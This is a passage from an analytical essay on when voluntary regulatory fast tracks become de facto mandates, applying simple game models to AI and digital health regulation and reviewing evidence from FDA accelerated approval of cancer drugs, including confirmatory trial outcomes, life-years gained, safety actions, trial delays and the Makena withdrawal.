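For the option to become compulsory, a company must also know how good its product is. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites a result by Dye (1985) that if some sellers don't know, those with poor products can hide among them. This could easily happen with AI, since a developer may not know how well its software works in a new hospital until monitoring begins. A company with a good product may also have a reason to refuse the option. Dranove and Jin cite work by Grubb (2007) on sellers with good results today who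 fear having to disclose worse ones later. Monitoring can last for years, and an AI product that does well at launch may get worse over that time.

Finally, buyers have to notice a company's silence and be suspicious of it. According to Dranove and Jin, restaurants have usually kept their hygiene reports private until regulations forced them to disclose, and apparently few diners took this as a warning. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in an experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Players with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the players receiving it were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. A hospital chain that buys software every year may get that feedback, but somebody choosing a health app probably won't. Buyers' suspicion should therefore put more pressure on companies that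 sell to professional buyers.

Buyers may instead see the fast track as a sign of weaker evidence, in which case the unravelling pushes companies toward ordinary review. Suppose ordinary review reveals a product's true value and costs the company 6 in delay, while buyers learn nothing from the fast track. By the same arithmetic, the three best companies choose ordinary review and the two weakest take the fast track, where buyers pay 55. A company with a good product would then find it hard to decline ordinary review.

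Grossman also considered products whose quality nobody can check before the sale. A seller can still offer a warranty that pays the buyer if the product fails. If a good product fails 5% of the time and a bad one 20%, promising to pay 100 for each failure costs the good seller an average of 5 per sale and the bad seller 20. Buyers can therefore infer that a seller who offers less than full cover is hiding a poor product. Postmarket duties could work the same way if they cost more for companies with worse products, as a duty to compensate injured users would. A fixed reporting duty costs good and bad companies the same, so accepting it reveals much less. The warranty argument also requires both sides to see when the product has failed, which is often difficult when the product is a diagnosis.

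### Pressure from government and large buyers

A large buyer can make an option compulsory by refusing to deal with any company that declines it. Suppose a company earns 10, has no close rivals, and would gain no sales from launching early. Joining the fast track would cost it 2 in monitoring. If a buyer responsible for 30% of its earnings insists on the fast track, refusing would cost the company 3. The company therefore joins, although it would have preferred that the fast track did not exist.

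US hospitals face similar pressure to become accredited. The Joint Commission on the Accreditation of Healthcare Organizations, an industry body, accredits hospitals, and Dranove and Jin report that many insurers refuse to pay for care at hospitals without its accreditation. Medicare could likewise push digital health companies to join TEMPO if it favoured participants' devices when paying for chronic care.

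Governments have other forms of leverage, including contracts, licences and merger approvals. Even if officials never threaten to use them, a company may agree to a voluntary review, such as the one in the 2026 US executive order on frontier AI, because it is unsure what would happen if it refused. This pressure is hard to document and can disappear when a new government takes office.

### Take-up, small companies and the standard route

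These routes lead to different predictions, summarised in the table. More than one can operate at once, so real markets may fit less neatly.

| | Race for early sales | Inference from refusal | Government or large buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the fast track | Companies with close rivals | Companies with the best products, then weaker ones until the cost outweighs the gain | Companies that depend on that buyer or government, even if they have no rivals |
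| Small companies that cannot afford monitoring | Lose sales to faster rivals | Look worse than they are | Lose that customer or official goodwill |
| The standard route | Shrinks to products without close rivals | Becomes a bad sign, or a good one if buyers trust review more | Survives for products sold to other customers |

When monitoring costs are fixed, a fast track can hurt a small company even if the company declines it. A small company might earn 2.5 on the standard route and gain 1.5 from a head start. If monitoring costs it 2, as it does a large company, being the only one to take the fast track would reduce its earnings by 0.5. Once its larger rivals take the fast track and win 1.5 of its sales, it earns 1 if it stays on the standard route and 0.5 if it joins them. It does better to stay, but it has still lost more than half of its earnings. A regulator could ease this problem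 by scaling the duties to the number of users or by paying for shared monitoring.

In other cases, speed can matter more to a small company. A start-up with eight months of money left may not survive a year-long review, so it might accept monitoring that looks far too expensive for its size. It would want the fast track even without a rival.

If most companies leave standard review, it may get worse for those that remain. Reviewers lose practice or move to other work, and the fixed costs of running the review fall on fewer applicants. Any extra delay makes the fast track's head start more valuable, so more companies switch. To keep the choice real, a regulator would have to keep funding and staffing standard review even as applications fall. Buyers who put more trust in standard review would also help, because they would give companies with good products a reason to keep using it.

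### Competition between countries

Governments can get into a similar race. If one country speeds up access, it may attract launches and investment from other countries, which may then loosen their own rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that this is happening with AI, as officials in several countries treat safety rules as an obstacle to beating their rivals, and that every country ends up less safe. Abiri also doubts that a country would gain much by winning, because the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In the two-company game, that would mean a small head start, but a government that overestimates its likely lead may race anyway.

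Abiri makes a legal and political argument and does not measure how often one country relaxed a rule because another had. A country with a large market also has some protection, since companies may accept a slower review to reach its customers.

### How to tell compulsion from attraction

Companies may all choose a fast track simply because it benefits them. In the original game, everything a company gained from a head start came from its rival. Suppose instead that 4 of the 6 comes from customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. A company that goes fast alone still earns 14, but its rival now earns 8. If both go fast, each keeps its new customers and earns 10 + 4 − 2 = 12. The fast track is still better by 4 whatever the rival does, so both companies take it, as before, but now both are better off than if it didn't exist. Heavy use of accelerated approval by drug companies, for example,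 would be consistent with either version of the game.

A fast track is a de facto mandate if companies that decline it end up much worse off than they were before it existed, and merely attractive if they keep roughly what they had. A company that declines sees its earnings fall from 10 to 4 in the original game and to 8 in the new version. Its earnings would stay at 10 if the entire head start came from new customers. The best evidence of compulsion would therefore be a large drop in sales among companies that stayed on the standard route, compared with similar companies in markets without a fast track.

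The pattern of lost sales can also help identify the route. Losses that begin when a rival launches early point to a race. If sales fall across many buyers even though no rival has launched sooner, those buyers may be treating the company's refusal as a bad sign. Losses concentrated at one large customer suggest pressure from that customer.

Researchers could also ask whether participants would prefer the fast track to close for everyone. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar problem among college students who used TikTok and Instagram. The platforms benefited their users on the usual measure, which takes other people's use as given, but the estimated benefit turned negative once the researchers included the harm to non-users. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026),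 reported that users in an experiment with more than 1,000 US students were willing to pay to deactivate platforms on their campus for four weeks.

A company's offer to pay to have the fast track closed is better evidence than a complaint, because a company might call the track compulsory just to get its duties reduced. But a company can be unable to decline the fast track without wanting it closed. Suppose early launch brought in 4 in new sales and took 6 from any rival that waited. A company that declined would fall from 10 to 4, so both companies would have to take the fast track, and both would be happy with the 12 they earned.

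TEMPO might allow a direct test of the race, because the FDA chooses which manufacturers take part. Researchers could compare companies outside the pilot whose close rivals got in with those whose close rivals applied and were rejected. If sales fell sharply only where a rival got in, that would be good evidence that companies cannot safely stay on the standard route. But the FDA does not choose participants at random, so researchers would have to rule out that it had picked rivals that were already growing faster.

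## Whether drugs approved early proved to work

In the worked example, the value of a fast track depended on the share of admitted products that were good. For cancer drugs, researchers can estimate that share from the record of accelerated approval, which goes back to 1992. The estimates differ widely, mostly because researchers disagree about what a drug has to do to count as working.

### How accelerated approval works

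In 1988 the activist group ACT UP protested at the FDA, demanding that the agency stop requiring placebo groups in trials of AIDS drugs and give patients much quicker access to any promising treatment. A week later, according to The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace*, the FDA announced that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses after mid-stage trials, and it could still require companies to run more trials afterwards. In 1992 it added surrogate endpoints to this arrangement and launched accelerated approval. Roche's HIV drug Hivid was the first to use the route. More than ten other HIV drugs followed over the next decade, and all of them later received regular approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Drives Momentum for Intractable, Fatal Diseases*.

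The FDA's *Project Confirm*, a public record of early cancer approvals, explains the steps:

1. A company develops a drug for a serious or life-threatening condition that existing treatments do not handle well enough.
2. Its trials show an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". For cancer this is usually the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink or disappear.
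3. The company and the FDA agree on a confirmatory trial and on dates for finishing and reporting it. The FDA then approves the drug, with a note on the label that continued approval may depend on the trial.
4. The company runs the trial, usually assigning patients at random to the new drug or an existing treatment.
5. If the trial confirms a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If not, the company can give up the approval, or the FDA can withdraw it after a public hearing. Sometimes the FDA leaves it in place while the company tries another trial.

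Each approval covers a particular use of a drug, called an indication, so a drug can lose approval for one use and stay on the market for others.

The evidence at the second step is limited. *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval* (Beaver, Howie and colleagues, 2018), the FDA's own review of its cancer approvals, found that 72% relied on trials in which every patient received the new drug. A response rate is still useful evidence in such a trial, because tumours seldom shrink by themselves. Survival times are much less useful, because nobody knows how long the same patients would have lived on another treatment. The trials before approval are also small. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2021) found a median of 164 patients in these trials and 520 in the confirmatory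 trials for 32 uses approved between 2009 and 2018.

The main use of accelerated approval has also shifted from infectious diseases to cancer. Infectious diseases accounted for 65% of accelerated approvals in the program's first ten years, but cancer accounted for 83% between 2012 and 2021, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. The advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, in *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, counted 344 approvals for all diseases by the end of 2024. The FDA had converted 54% of them to full approval, 13% had left the market and 32% were still pending.

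### Liu and colleagues' 46 cancer approvals

Conversion to regular approval shows that the FDA was satisfied, but not necessarily that patients lived longer or better. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) used public records to identify 129 pairings of a cancer drug with a use that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 46 had been approved by the end of 2017, which allowed more than five years of follow-up. Liu and colleagues checked whether the confirmatory trials had shown an improvement in overall survival (the time until death from any cause) or in quality of life.

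Trials had shown that the drug worked for 20 of the 46 early approvals. They had not shown this for 19, and seven had no result yet. The FDA converted all 20 successful ones to full approval, according to MDedge.

| Result of confirmatory trials | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Neither | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
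| No result yet | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 29 | 10 | 7 | 46 |

Of the 46 drugs, 20 showed a benefit and seven had no results yet. Among the 39 with results, 51% showed a benefit and 49% did not. Some readers concluded that 57% of the drugs had failed, but that figure includes the seven without results. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* quoted with disapproval the headline claim that most of these drugs "fail confirmatory trials". Once the last seven have results, the share of all 46 that showed a benefit could be anywhere from 43% to 59%.

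The trials did not show all 19 to be useless. Liu told BioSpace in *Study Suggests Accelerated Approval Doesn't Always Lead to Clinical Benefit* that companies had often designed the trials around other measures, such as progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. A trial big enough to detect slower tumour growth can be too small or too short to detect longer survival. The count of 20 successes could also be too generous. AACR, the cancer research association where Liu's team presented the work, cautioned in its press release *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* that a statistically significant gain may be too small to matter to a patient.

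*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher success rate of 69% for the uses in Liu's cohort with reported results. That figure equals 20 divided by the 29 conversions, so it probably leaves out the ten withdrawn uses, which belong in any count of how often early approval worked out.

Liu and colleagues also examined the evidence for all 48 conversions among the 129 pairings. Nineteen (40%) were based on longer overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival, and seven on tumour response, with or without its duration. The FDA converted the last one despite a negative trial. They reported that 60% of conversions relied on surrogate measures, counting the one with the negative trial. In those cases the company met its obligation to prove a benefit without showing that patients lived longer or felt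 better.

Cliff, the senior author, said that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it then becomes harder to get further trials finished or to remove the drug. If AI developers got faster market access in exchange for duties after release, converting their approvals on weak evidence would amount to ending those duties early.

### What counts as a benefit

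The FDA's own figures sound much better. Beaver and colleagues counted 93 accelerated approvals for cancer up to May 2017. Benefit had been verified for 51 of them, and only five had left the market. They concluded that "only a small portion" fail. In 2022 Julia Beaver, by then a senior official in the agency's cancer centre, told The Cancer Letter that withdrawals had reached about 12%. She said that rate was appropriate given that patients got transformative drugs years earlier, and that some people might even think the FDA was being too cautious. She had a point, because a regulator that never approved a drug that failed would almost certainly reject some that worked.

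But the share withdrawn so far is a poor measure of failure, because it counts unresolved approvals as if they had not failed. When Beaver and colleagues finished their review, 37 of the 93 were unresolved. Failures also tend to take longer to resolve than successes. By May 2026 the FDA's website listed 124 conversions and 31 withdrawals for cancer, according to BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). One in five approvals with a final outcome had therefore ended in withdrawal, up from about one in eleven in 2017.

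*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest recent count, since it looked only for longer survival in randomised trials. Of 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020, 27 showed longer survival, 30 did not and 33 had no clear answer. The table gives each success rate first as a share of all approvals and then as a share of those with an outcome.

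| Count | What counted as success | Approvals | Share of all | Share with an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver and colleagues | The FDA verified a benefit | 93 | 55% | 91% |
| Liu and colleagues | The FDA converted the approval | 46 | 63% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues | Longer survival or better quality of life | 46 | 43% | 51% |
| Naci and colleagues | Longer survival | 90 | 30% | 47% |

The two rows from Liu and colleagues cover the same drugs, so the difference between 74% and 51% comes entirely from how success is defined. The result of the worked example was very sensitive to the share of good products, so someone using data on real cancer drugs could reach almost any conclusion by choosing the definition.

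Liu and colleagues set aside progression-free survival and tumour response because these often correlate poorly with how long patients live. The usual cautionary example is bevacizumab (Avastin), which the FDA approved for breast cancer in 2008 because it had a modest effect on tumour growth. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recounts that the confirmatory trial did not show that women lived longer, and that the side effects could be life-threatening. The FDA revoked the breast cancer approval in 2011.

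BioCentury's commentary argued that a drug may work even if no trial has proved it, and that for some cancers nobody could run the trial Liu and colleagues wanted. Its best example is Gleevec, which turned chronic myeloid leukaemia from a fatal disease into a manageable one. Gleevec received accelerated approval in 2001 and full approval two years later, based on progression-free survival. Nobody has run a randomised trial designed to show that it extends life, because no patient would accept being denied it. The same difficulty affects newer drugs for the disease, and two of the conversions to full approval that Liu and colleagues singled out as lacking survival or quality-of-life data were for such drugs. Survival can also look the same in both arms of a trial if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse.

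Those are good reasons not to demand survival data for every cancer. But BioCentury went too far on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It wrote that none of the 17 drugs approved for it since 2003 had been shown to extend survival, even though newly diagnosed patients now live about ten years instead of two. Naci and colleagues used survival results from trials to credit early access to myeloma drugs with 8,159 extra years of life among older Americans, so some trials had evidently found that patients lived longer.

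The difficulty of measuring survival also doesn't explain why companies so seldom show that their drugs improve quality of life, which Liu and colleagues would have accepted. In AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, Cliff suggested matching the measure to the disease. Trials in quickly fatal cancers such as glioblastoma would focus on survival, and trials in slower cancers would collect good data on quality of life alongside their other measures. That would answer most of BioCentury's objection.

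Researchers can validate a surrogate after the FDA has started using it for accelerated approvals, as they did with HIV. The early HIV approvals relied on the amount of virus in a patient's blood, which later proved to predict how well the drugs worked. The FDA could then use it for regular approval, and HIV drugs no longer needed the accelerated route. Researchers can test a cancer surrogate in the same way only if enough trials go on to measure survival. If a company can use a surrogate both to get an approval and to confirm it, the company may never measure the drug's effect on survival.

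### Years of life gained

*The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (Patterson and colleagues, 2024) criticizes Liu's team for counting approvals, which treats a drug for a few hundred patients the same as one for tens of thousands. Patterson and colleagues work at the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies fund, but the criticism is sound, since the total gain to patients is what matters to the public.

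The FDA puts the head start at a median of 3.1 years. Its officials gave the same figure in 2022 for the median time taken to confirm a cancer drug's benefit, so the agency seems to have assumed that each drug would otherwise have arrived on the day its approval was converted to regular approval. The actual head start might have been shorter. Naci and colleagues found that the median confirmatory trial lasted 17 months, and a company that couldn't sell its drug until the trial ended would have had good reason to start the trial early and finish it quickly.

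Patterson and colleagues preferred an estimate by Benedict and colleagues (2024), who calculated that early access to cancer drugs between 2006 and 2022 gave about 911,000 US patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life. That is about three and a half months per patient. With other assumptions, the total ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 years. *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* covered the 69 treatments that had survival data and states that Johnson & Johnson funded the research.

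Naci and colleagues, most of them at universities, made a similar calculation for people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older adults. They estimated how many people used each drug between its accelerated approval and its conversion or withdrawal, stopping at the end of 2020. Using survival times from trials, they modelled how long those people would live on the new drug and on the older treatment. They estimated that the new drugs added 76,164 years of life for 178,708 patients, or about five months each. Some of their assumptions lowered the total, such as counting no gain for drugs without survival data. Others raised it, such as assuming the use with the largest survival gain when insurance claims did not show which of several similar uses a patient had received a drug for.

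Three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68% of the years of life gained, and the other 87 together accounted for about 24,000 years. Forty-one of the 90 uses brought no gain, and four appeared to shorten lives. Only 30% of the uses had a proven survival benefit, but about 45% of patients received a drug for one of those uses, so doctors used the effective drugs more heavily.

Patients can also be exposed to a weak drug for longer than a strong one, because early success ends the trial period sooner. The three of six breast cancer uses that showed a survival benefit took an average of 16 months to reach conversion, while the other three took 36 months to reach conversion or withdrawal. As a result, 31,245 Medicare patients gained only 1,648 years of life from breast cancer drugs approved early, or less than three weeks each. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval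 Program in Oncology*, a conference abstract, credited ten breast cancer drugs with nearly 160,000 years of life among 233,305 patients of all ages, or about eight months each. Younger patients may have gained more, but such a large difference suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the choice of drugs and modelling assumptions.

Naci and colleagues estimated that Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. US analysts often use $100,000 to $150,000 as the limit for good value. Medicare spent two-thirds of the extra money on drug uses with no survival benefit or an unknown one.

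To and colleagues tried to avoid trial-based modelling by using the medical records of patients in about 280 US cancer clinics. They compared patients who took one of these drugs during its early period with similar patients who received standard treatment during that period or up to five years before it. Survival was significantly longer with the drug in 15 of the 23 uses and significantly shorter in none. The estimated gain was about 51,000 years of life among 118,000 people. Three of the four researchers work for Genentech, which makes some of the drugs.

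Their comparison probably favours the new drugs. Patients treated later could also benefit from better treatments after their cancer progressed. When a drug targeted a genetic trait, the comparison group sometimes included people without the trait, whose outlook may differ. Three of the four uses that later left the market looked better than standard treatment on at least one measure in this comparison. The trials may have missed a real benefit, but randomised trials are less prone to errors caused by differences between patient groups, so their results deserve more weight when they disagree with the comparison.

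### Safety after approval

A drug can extend life on average and still carry dangers that small early trials missed. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. They found 123 safety events, which affected 32% of the drugs. Only three were withdrawals for safety reasons, and the rest were new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) or FDA safety communications.

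Drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of safety events of other drugs after Downing and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.21, so the true difference could be small or very large. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had about half the rate of the rest. That suggests that a quick review isn't dangerous in itself and that weak evidence is a likelier cause of safety problems, although the FDA may have found the safest drugs easiest to review.

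*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 new cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, when cancer drugs dominated the route. By April 2025 the FDA had taken some safety action on 36 of them (69%), with a median of 2.2 years to the first. This figure isn't directly comparable with Downing's 32%, because it also counts ordinary additions to the warnings on a label, which made up most of the total. Six drugs received new boxed warnings, four were the subject of safety communications and two left the market for safety reasons, so at most 12 of the 52 (23%) had an event by Downing's definition. That is close to the 21.4% that Fricker, writing for the news service ecancer, reported for cancer and blood drugs in Downing's cohort, though the newer drugs have had less time for problems to appear.

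More safety actions can also reflect closer monitoring. Of the 13 drugs whose required trials included safety analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 whose trials did not. Drugs that kept their approval received more new warnings than those that lost it, perhaps because more people took them for longer. A new warning often means that oversight after release is working, and a drug with none may just have been studied by few people.

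A drug that proves ineffective can harm patients even if no new side effects are found. Kesselheim, one of Liu's co-authors, pointed out in an interview with Clinical Advances in Hematology & Oncology (2025) that people who take such a drug bear its risks and may miss a better treatment. Naci and colleagues estimated that 30,374 Medicare patients, 17% of those with early access, took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. In 2020 the share was 26%.

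ESMO's *Patient Exposure to Anticancer Drugs Subsequently Withdrawn from the FDA Accelerated Approval* (2023) describes a study by Parikh and colleagues of how widely doctors adopted drugs that later failed. They chose five cancers in which companies had withdrawn an approved use of a drug after a negative trial. Between approval and withdrawal, 26% of the treatments that patients started were for one of these uses, and in stomach cancer the share was 41%. Because the researchers picked known failures, their figures don't measure how often early approvals fail, but they do show that doctors prescribed unproven drugs widely rather than reserving them for a few desperate cases. Later research, reported in Craven's *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (2025), found that doctors did reduce their use of drugs after a negative trial.

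### What full review would have changed

Nobody can observe how the same drugs would have fared under ordinary review. Companies seek accelerated approval for particular drugs, and the FDA grants it where patients are very ill and have few alternatives. If those drugs do worse than others, the cause could be the approval route or the disease. Downing and colleagues could adjust only for differences on record when the FDA approved each drug. Liu's cohort has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether cancer drugs with regular approval do any better than 43%. Some of those drugs also reach the market on tumour response alone.

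If the FDA had demanded full proof for Liu's 46 uses before sale, the ten that left the market would probably never have reached it, and patients would have waited longer for the 20 that helped. But companies might have abandoned some of those 20 for lack of money, or finished their trials sooner because patients could get the drug only by taking part. Any estimate of lives saved or lost through early approval depends on guesses about what companies and patients would have done.

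Early approval also changes how a drug is tested afterward. The FDA acknowledges that once a drug is on sale, patients may not want to join a trial in which they might not receive it. Companies therefore often run the confirmatory trial in people at an earlier stage of the disease. In Liu's study, only 18 of the 48 conversions were for the same use as the original approval.

Confirmatory trials can leave it permanently unclear whether a drug helped the patients it was approved for. The FDA approved nivolumab for patients with small cell lung cancer who had already tried at least two other treatments. The confirmatory trials, which tested it in people who had tried one or none, failed, and that approval ended. To and colleagues later found that the sicker patients who had taken nivolumab lived 5.5 months longer on average than their comparison group. The drug may have helped those patients,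 or the comparison may have been biased. The confirmatory trials could not show which, because they tested different people.

Lola Fashoyin-Aje, an FDA official, suggested a way around this in the Cancer Letter interview. A company would run a single randomised trial, use early results on tumour response to seek accelerated approval, and keep following the same patients to see how long they lived. Some patients in the comparison group might still switch to the new drug once it was on sale, but the company would already have enrolled the right patients and assigned them at random.

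## How drug companies used the route and kept their promises

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug early if it agrees to prove later that the drug works. Companies that chose this route had to run a trial that might end those sales.

### Who took the offer

About a third of cancer drugs reached the US market through accelerated approval, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’*. Shkabari and colleagues found a lower share in a count that included new uses of older drugs and left out blood cancers. Over a quarter of the 385 approvals they examined from 2006 to 2025 were accelerated, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

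Companies mostly use the route to launch new drugs. In 2025 the FDA gave accelerated approval to eight of the 17 entirely new cancer drugs it approved, but to only one of the 38 new uses it approved for drugs already on sale. A company that already sells a drug has income while it waits for a longer trial, which may explain some of the difference.

Some companies reached the market on early evidence without having to confirm it. The share of cancer approvals based on response rate rose from 10% in 2006–2010 to 42.6% in 2021–2025, and most of the recent approvals that relied on surrogate endpoints were regular approvals. Shkabari and colleagues objected that regular approval on such evidence removes the "safety net" of a confirmatory trial. A company that can get regular approval this way has little reason to accept the duty to run a confirmatory trial in exchange for early access.

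### When a rival can close the route

The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* requires the FDA to consider "the availability or lack of alternative treatments" when deciding on accelerated approval. In practice, a new drug has to offer a meaningful advantage over any existing treatment. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) reports that the FDA now defines unmet medical need more strictly. A rival drug's full approval can close the accelerated route, but its accelerated approval normally doesn't, because the FDA does not count a drug as available therapy until its benefit is confirmed.

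Suppose two companies are developing similar drugs for the same cancer. The first company's drug gets accelerated approval in 2021 and regular approval in 2024. In 2023 the second company could still get accelerated approval by showing that its drug shrinks tumours. By 2025 it would have to show an advantage over the first drug, perhaps by testing the two against each other, or wait until it had enough evidence for regular approval.

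The second company therefore has a reason to hurry even if the first would take none of its patients. The first company has a reason to finish its confirmatory trial quickly, since full approval makes it harder for others to follow. This incentive would help a regulator, because competition would reward a company for keeping its promise.

Whether companies respond this way is harder to establish. A direct test would compare companies whose rivals were close to full approval with companies that had no such rival, to see which applied sooner or on smaller trials. In the most detailed study of timing, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues examined 18 features of drugs and their trials, such as the type of cancer and the size of the trial, but none concerned rivals. The study therefore can't be used to tell how often companies act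 on the motive to race that the rule gives them.

The approval figures also do not show that the route is a de facto mandate. It would be one only if companies that declined it were much worse off than before it existed, and the figures record only which route each drug took, not what its maker would have earned on the other. They also give some evidence against compulsion, since most cancer approvals are regular and many of those rest on surrogate endpoints. Compulsion is most plausible for a small company with one new drug. If its early results are good enough only for accelerated approval, declining that route may mean several more years without income.

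### How promptly companies ran the trials

In a March 2025 study, Tibau and colleagues followed all 166 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 30 had been withdrawn, and 34 were still unresolved. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

For the 102 conversions, the table compares the median number of years from accelerated to regular approval.

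| Feature | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| The confirmatory trial had started before approval | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| The label carried a boxed warning at approval | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| The early trial showed only a low benefit | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| The confirmatory trial showed longer survival | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| The confirmatory trial showed better quality of life | 2.3 | 4.2 |

Drugs with weaker results or more serious known dangers took longer to confirm, so patients took the drugs that most needed checking for the longest time before confirmation. Tibau and colleagues concluded that doctors and patients should treat a delay in confirmation as a warning sign.

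The delay could be deliberate, because a company that doubts its drug earns more by finding out later. But a large benefit also shows up sooner in a trial than a small one, so trials of good drugs would finish first even if every company worked equally hard. The study can't separate these explanations. It also compared features one at a time. Companies may start trials early for the drugs they trust most, so an early start probably accounts for less than the full 2.8-year gap. Leaving out the 34 unresolved uses makes all the times look shorter, since they include some of the slowest trials.

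The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), who audits the FDA, published a wider count in 2022. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 278 drug applications for all diseases, from the start of the programme to the end of 2021. Companies had completed the trials for 139, in an average of 48 months, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Another 35 were for drugs that had left the market. The remaining 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had missed at least one original completion date. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late.

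About a third of the applications with unfinished trials were behind schedule. That figure probably understates how often companies ran late, because a quarter of all 278 approvals dated from 2020 and 2021 and many of their trials were not yet due. In a separate study reported by HCPLive, 46% of trials for cancer drugs and 93% of trials for other drugs were late, though the second group included only 15 late trials. Half of the 54 late trials had finished by September 2021, a median of one year after the deadline.

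Companies were not always to blame for delays. The inspector general found that the main causes included changes in the standard of care and in the ownership of drugs, BioPharma Dive reported. When doctors adopt a better treatment, patients have less reason to join a trial in which half would receive the old one.

From 2018 to 2021 Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. This indicates how much companies can earn from drugs while they still owe proof that the drugs work. The total includes money spent before the deadlines passed. HHS OIG did not find that all of the money was wasted, and some of the drugs may work.

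Failed drugs now appear to leave the market sooner. Among the cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017 that Liu and colleagues followed, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period, according to AACR. The time to conversion to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

The fall in withdrawal time is less impressive than it looks. The study ended in 2023, so a drug approved in 2013 could have spent ten years on the market before withdrawal, but one approved in 2017 could have spent only about six. The study would have missed any slower withdrawals of the later drugs, and there were only ten withdrawals in all. The same cutoff would make conversions look faster, so the rise in conversion time is harder to dismiss. Companies may have been slower, or the FDA may have waited for better evidence.

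A failed trial does not end sales by itself. Catherine Hwang and colleagues studied four cancer drug uses that companies eventually withdrew, according to Healio. The first negative results came between 12 and 113 months after approval, and the companies withdrew the uses between one and 47 months after that. A company can lengthen that second period by contesting a negative result.

### Makena

Makena is a synthetic hormone that doctors injected weekly to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. A trial of 463 women had found fewer births before 37 weeks among those who received the drug. That trial was not designed to show whether their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one.

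The second trial had nearly four times as many participants, and its results came out in 2019. The drug had no significant effect on births before 35 weeks or on death and serious illness among newborns. A committee of outside advisers voted nine to seven that year to recommend withdrawal, according to Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*.

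The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal on October 5, 2020. Nine days later the company asked for a hearing, as the rules allowed. Witten (2023), the FDA official in charge of the hearing, recounts what followed in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA considers the request for a hearing | October 2020 to August 2021 | 10 months |
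| Both sides prepare | August 2021 to October 2022 | 14 months |
| Hearing | October 17–19, 2022 | 3 days |
| The FDA reaches a final decision | October 2022 to April 2023 | Almost 6 months |

To prepare for the hearing, Witten had to settle disputes over documents, write questions for a new advisory committee and find its members. Covis, which bought Makena's owner after the request for a hearing, could keep selling the drug throughout.

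Covis agreed that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, but argued that the trial had enrolled lower-risk women. Black women, who have a higher rate of premature birth, made up 59% of the first trial and 7% of the second, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Covis also identified 87 higher-risk women in the second trial who, by its analysis, had benefited.

The drug centre had checked whether race or other risk factors changed the drug's effect and found no group in which it worked. It objected that Covis had chosen its subgroup and a new measure of success, the time until delivery, after seeing the results. That measure would count a stillbirth the same as a live birth.

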